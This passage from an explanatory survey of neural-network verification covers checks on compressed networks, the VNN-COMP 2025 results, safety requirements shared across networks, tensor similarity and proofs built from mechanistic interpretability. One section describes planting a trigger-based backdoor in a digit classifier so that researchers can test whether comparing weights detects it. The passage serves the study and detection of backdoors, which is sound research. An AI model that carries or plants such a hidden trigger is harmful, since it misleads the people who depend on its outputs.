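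A certificate of this kind also lacks the main advantage of a proof over testing, because it doesn't rule out large differences on rare inputs. The narrow-spike function agrees with the zero function on 99.9998% of its interval, so the pair meets the definition for any γ up to that value, however high the spike is.

Each compressed copy of a network also needs its own check. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) notes that verifying one compressed network cannot by itself establish what a whole family of possible compressed networks can achieve. Part of the original network's proof may be reusable, though. *MUC-G4* (2025) saves the combinations of active and inactive units that this proof ruled out, then tries to rule them out again for the copy. This works fairly well when compression only rounds the weights. Pruning changes the pattern of active and inactive units more, so the search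 takes longer, and the paper says its overall running times may be unsatisfactory.

### The largest networks

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems, most of which concern a single network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 groups of problems and seven ranked tools. α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce a valid counterexample, because a counterexample is much easier to check than a proof.

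The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change, while others allowed small changes to all 150,528 input values. An image generator combined with a second network had up to 68 million parameters but only five free inputs. Transformers were far smaller, with at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, because they are harder to verify. These sizes describe the problems the organisers set, whether or not any tool solved them.

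One group of problems resembles an equivalence check between a network and a simpler function that people can read. The task is to determine whether a network that steers a taxiing aircraft (203,000 parameters, four inputs) stays within a margin of a piecewise-linear model.

Equivalence checkers have mostly compared small networks. The largest network in the VeryDiff experiments had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 2.9 million weights. In 2026, Li and colleagues still tested SimCert on ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The networks in both studies were far smaller than large language models.

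### Properties that different networks can share

For two networks from separate training runs, a checker will usually return a counterexample if it returns anything. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 described earlier disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images, so ordinary testing already shows that they aren't equivalent. Checkers can often find counterexamples easily. *Geometric Path Enumeration* built 900 test regions around inputs on which two networks were known to differ. With two minutes for each region, NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 of them, and MILPEquiv found one in at most 315.

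For such networks, it is more useful to check whether each meets the same safety requirement. In the three-bit example, "output bit 1" and "output bit 2" give different outputs on every unseen input. But neither changes its output from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. Of the 16 functions that fit the training data, nine have this property. A checker could therefore confirm that networks that learned these two functions both have it, even though the networks are not equivalent.

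The competition includes requirements of this kind. For example, one group of networks estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. The tools must check that the estimate stays in an expected range for certain sensor readings and moves in the right direction when the readings change.

However, someone has to write these requirements down. Teuber and colleagues describe specifying what a network should do as a difficult problem that is at most partly solved. They describe equivalence as comparatively easy to specify because the original network serves as the specification. But a copy that is equivalent to a faulty original has the same faults. Requirements such as "never kidnap anyone", from the Siri example, are even harder to specify because no simple constraint on a network's output numbers expresses them.

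People must also specify the inputs on which the requirement should hold, and nobody has a formula for "all realistic photographs of a road". One group of competition problems avoids this by placing an image generator in front of the network under test. The generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and the checker tests whether the network's estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. A proof then covers every picture the generator can make from those inputs, but not real photographs that it can't reproduce.

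Each new training run needs a new proof of the requirement. The experiment with ten digit classifiers showed that a verification program can succeed on many pictures for one seed and on few for another, even when the networks' accuracy is almost the same.

### Comparing functions through their weights

Some kinds of network are much easier to compare than ReLU networks. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses networks whose units multiply two weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU, so the outputs are polynomials in the inputs. Two polynomials agree everywhere only if they have the same coefficients after equal terms, such as x₁x₂ and x₂x₁, are combined.

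Their measure, tensor similarity, compares two networks A and B by averaging over all inputs x from a standard bell curve:

similarity = E[A(x) · B(x)] / √(E[|A(x)|²] · E[|B(x)|²])

For polynomials, an efficient layer-by-layer method can calculate these averages exactly from the weights, without sampling any inputs. The order of the hidden units does not affect the result. The similarity is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number does not change its labels, so two classifiers with a similarity of exactly 1 agree on the label of every input.

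To test the measure, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of house numbers. They added a small black diamond to 10% of the training pictures and labelled all of these as 9. The network then classified 96% of pictures with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test pictures was still 81%. They compared versions of the network saved before and after they planted the backdoor, and calculated how much more similar the versions were within each group than between groups.

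| Comparison | Separation between the groups |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean pictures | 0.09 |
| Weights, compared directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on pictures with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity separated the groups better than any other method that didn't require knowing about the backdoor. Comparing outputs on pictures with the diamond worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. The main experiments compared versions from a single training run, so they don't show the similarity between networks trained from different seeds.

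A similarity close to 1 gives a much weaker guarantee than one of exactly 1. The functions x and x + 0.01x³ have a similarity of 0.9997, but at x = 10 the first outputs 10 and the second outputs 20. Under the bell curve, inputs that far out have a probability of about 10⁻²³, so they hardly affect the average. Tensor similarity, like the disagreement rate, can therefore be almost perfect for two functions that differ greatly on rare inputs.

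The method also does not work on standard transformers or ReLU networks, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues doubt that any equally good measure exists for them. They cite evidence that polynomial networks can compete with standard ones, but the largest model they tested was a two-layer transformer.

### Explanations of how a network works

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network has learned. If they found the same algorithm in two networks, they might conclude that the two compute the same function. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation even for one network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR and searched for every part of it that could do the task alone.

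They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each part's units as logic gates. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for each in the network. One combines "A or B" with "not both", and the other combines "A but not B" with "B but not A". Both matched the network perfectly under a standard test that changes internal values and checks the effect on the output. They found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network.

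As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one. Choosing the explanation with the fewest units did not narrow them to one either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that worked. It is unknown whether language models have the same problem.

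Finding the same algorithm in two networks is weak evidence that they work the same way, because each network might match many other algorithms equally well. It is also weak evidence that they agree on unusual inputs, because researchers check an explanation only on the inputs they choose.

An explanation of how a network works doesn't have to be unique to be useful in a proof, as long as every step of the proof is valid. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. Running such a network on every input would prove its accuracy, but four numbers between 0 and 63 already give about 16.8 million inputs. Understanding how the network finds the largest number allows a shorter proof, which handles many inputs together and bounds the error for all of them.

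Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The strategies also carried over across seeds, even though each network had different weights, so one strategy can apply to many networks without a proof that they are equivalent.

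These proofs give a lower limit on accuracy, which also limits how often two networks can disagree. But they don't show which inputs the errors fall on, so they can't rule out a failure on a particular rare input. Extending them to larger networks is difficult because trained weights contain many small, unexplained irregularities. A proof has to use the worst case for each one, and these worst-case errors compound until the bound is too weak to be useful.
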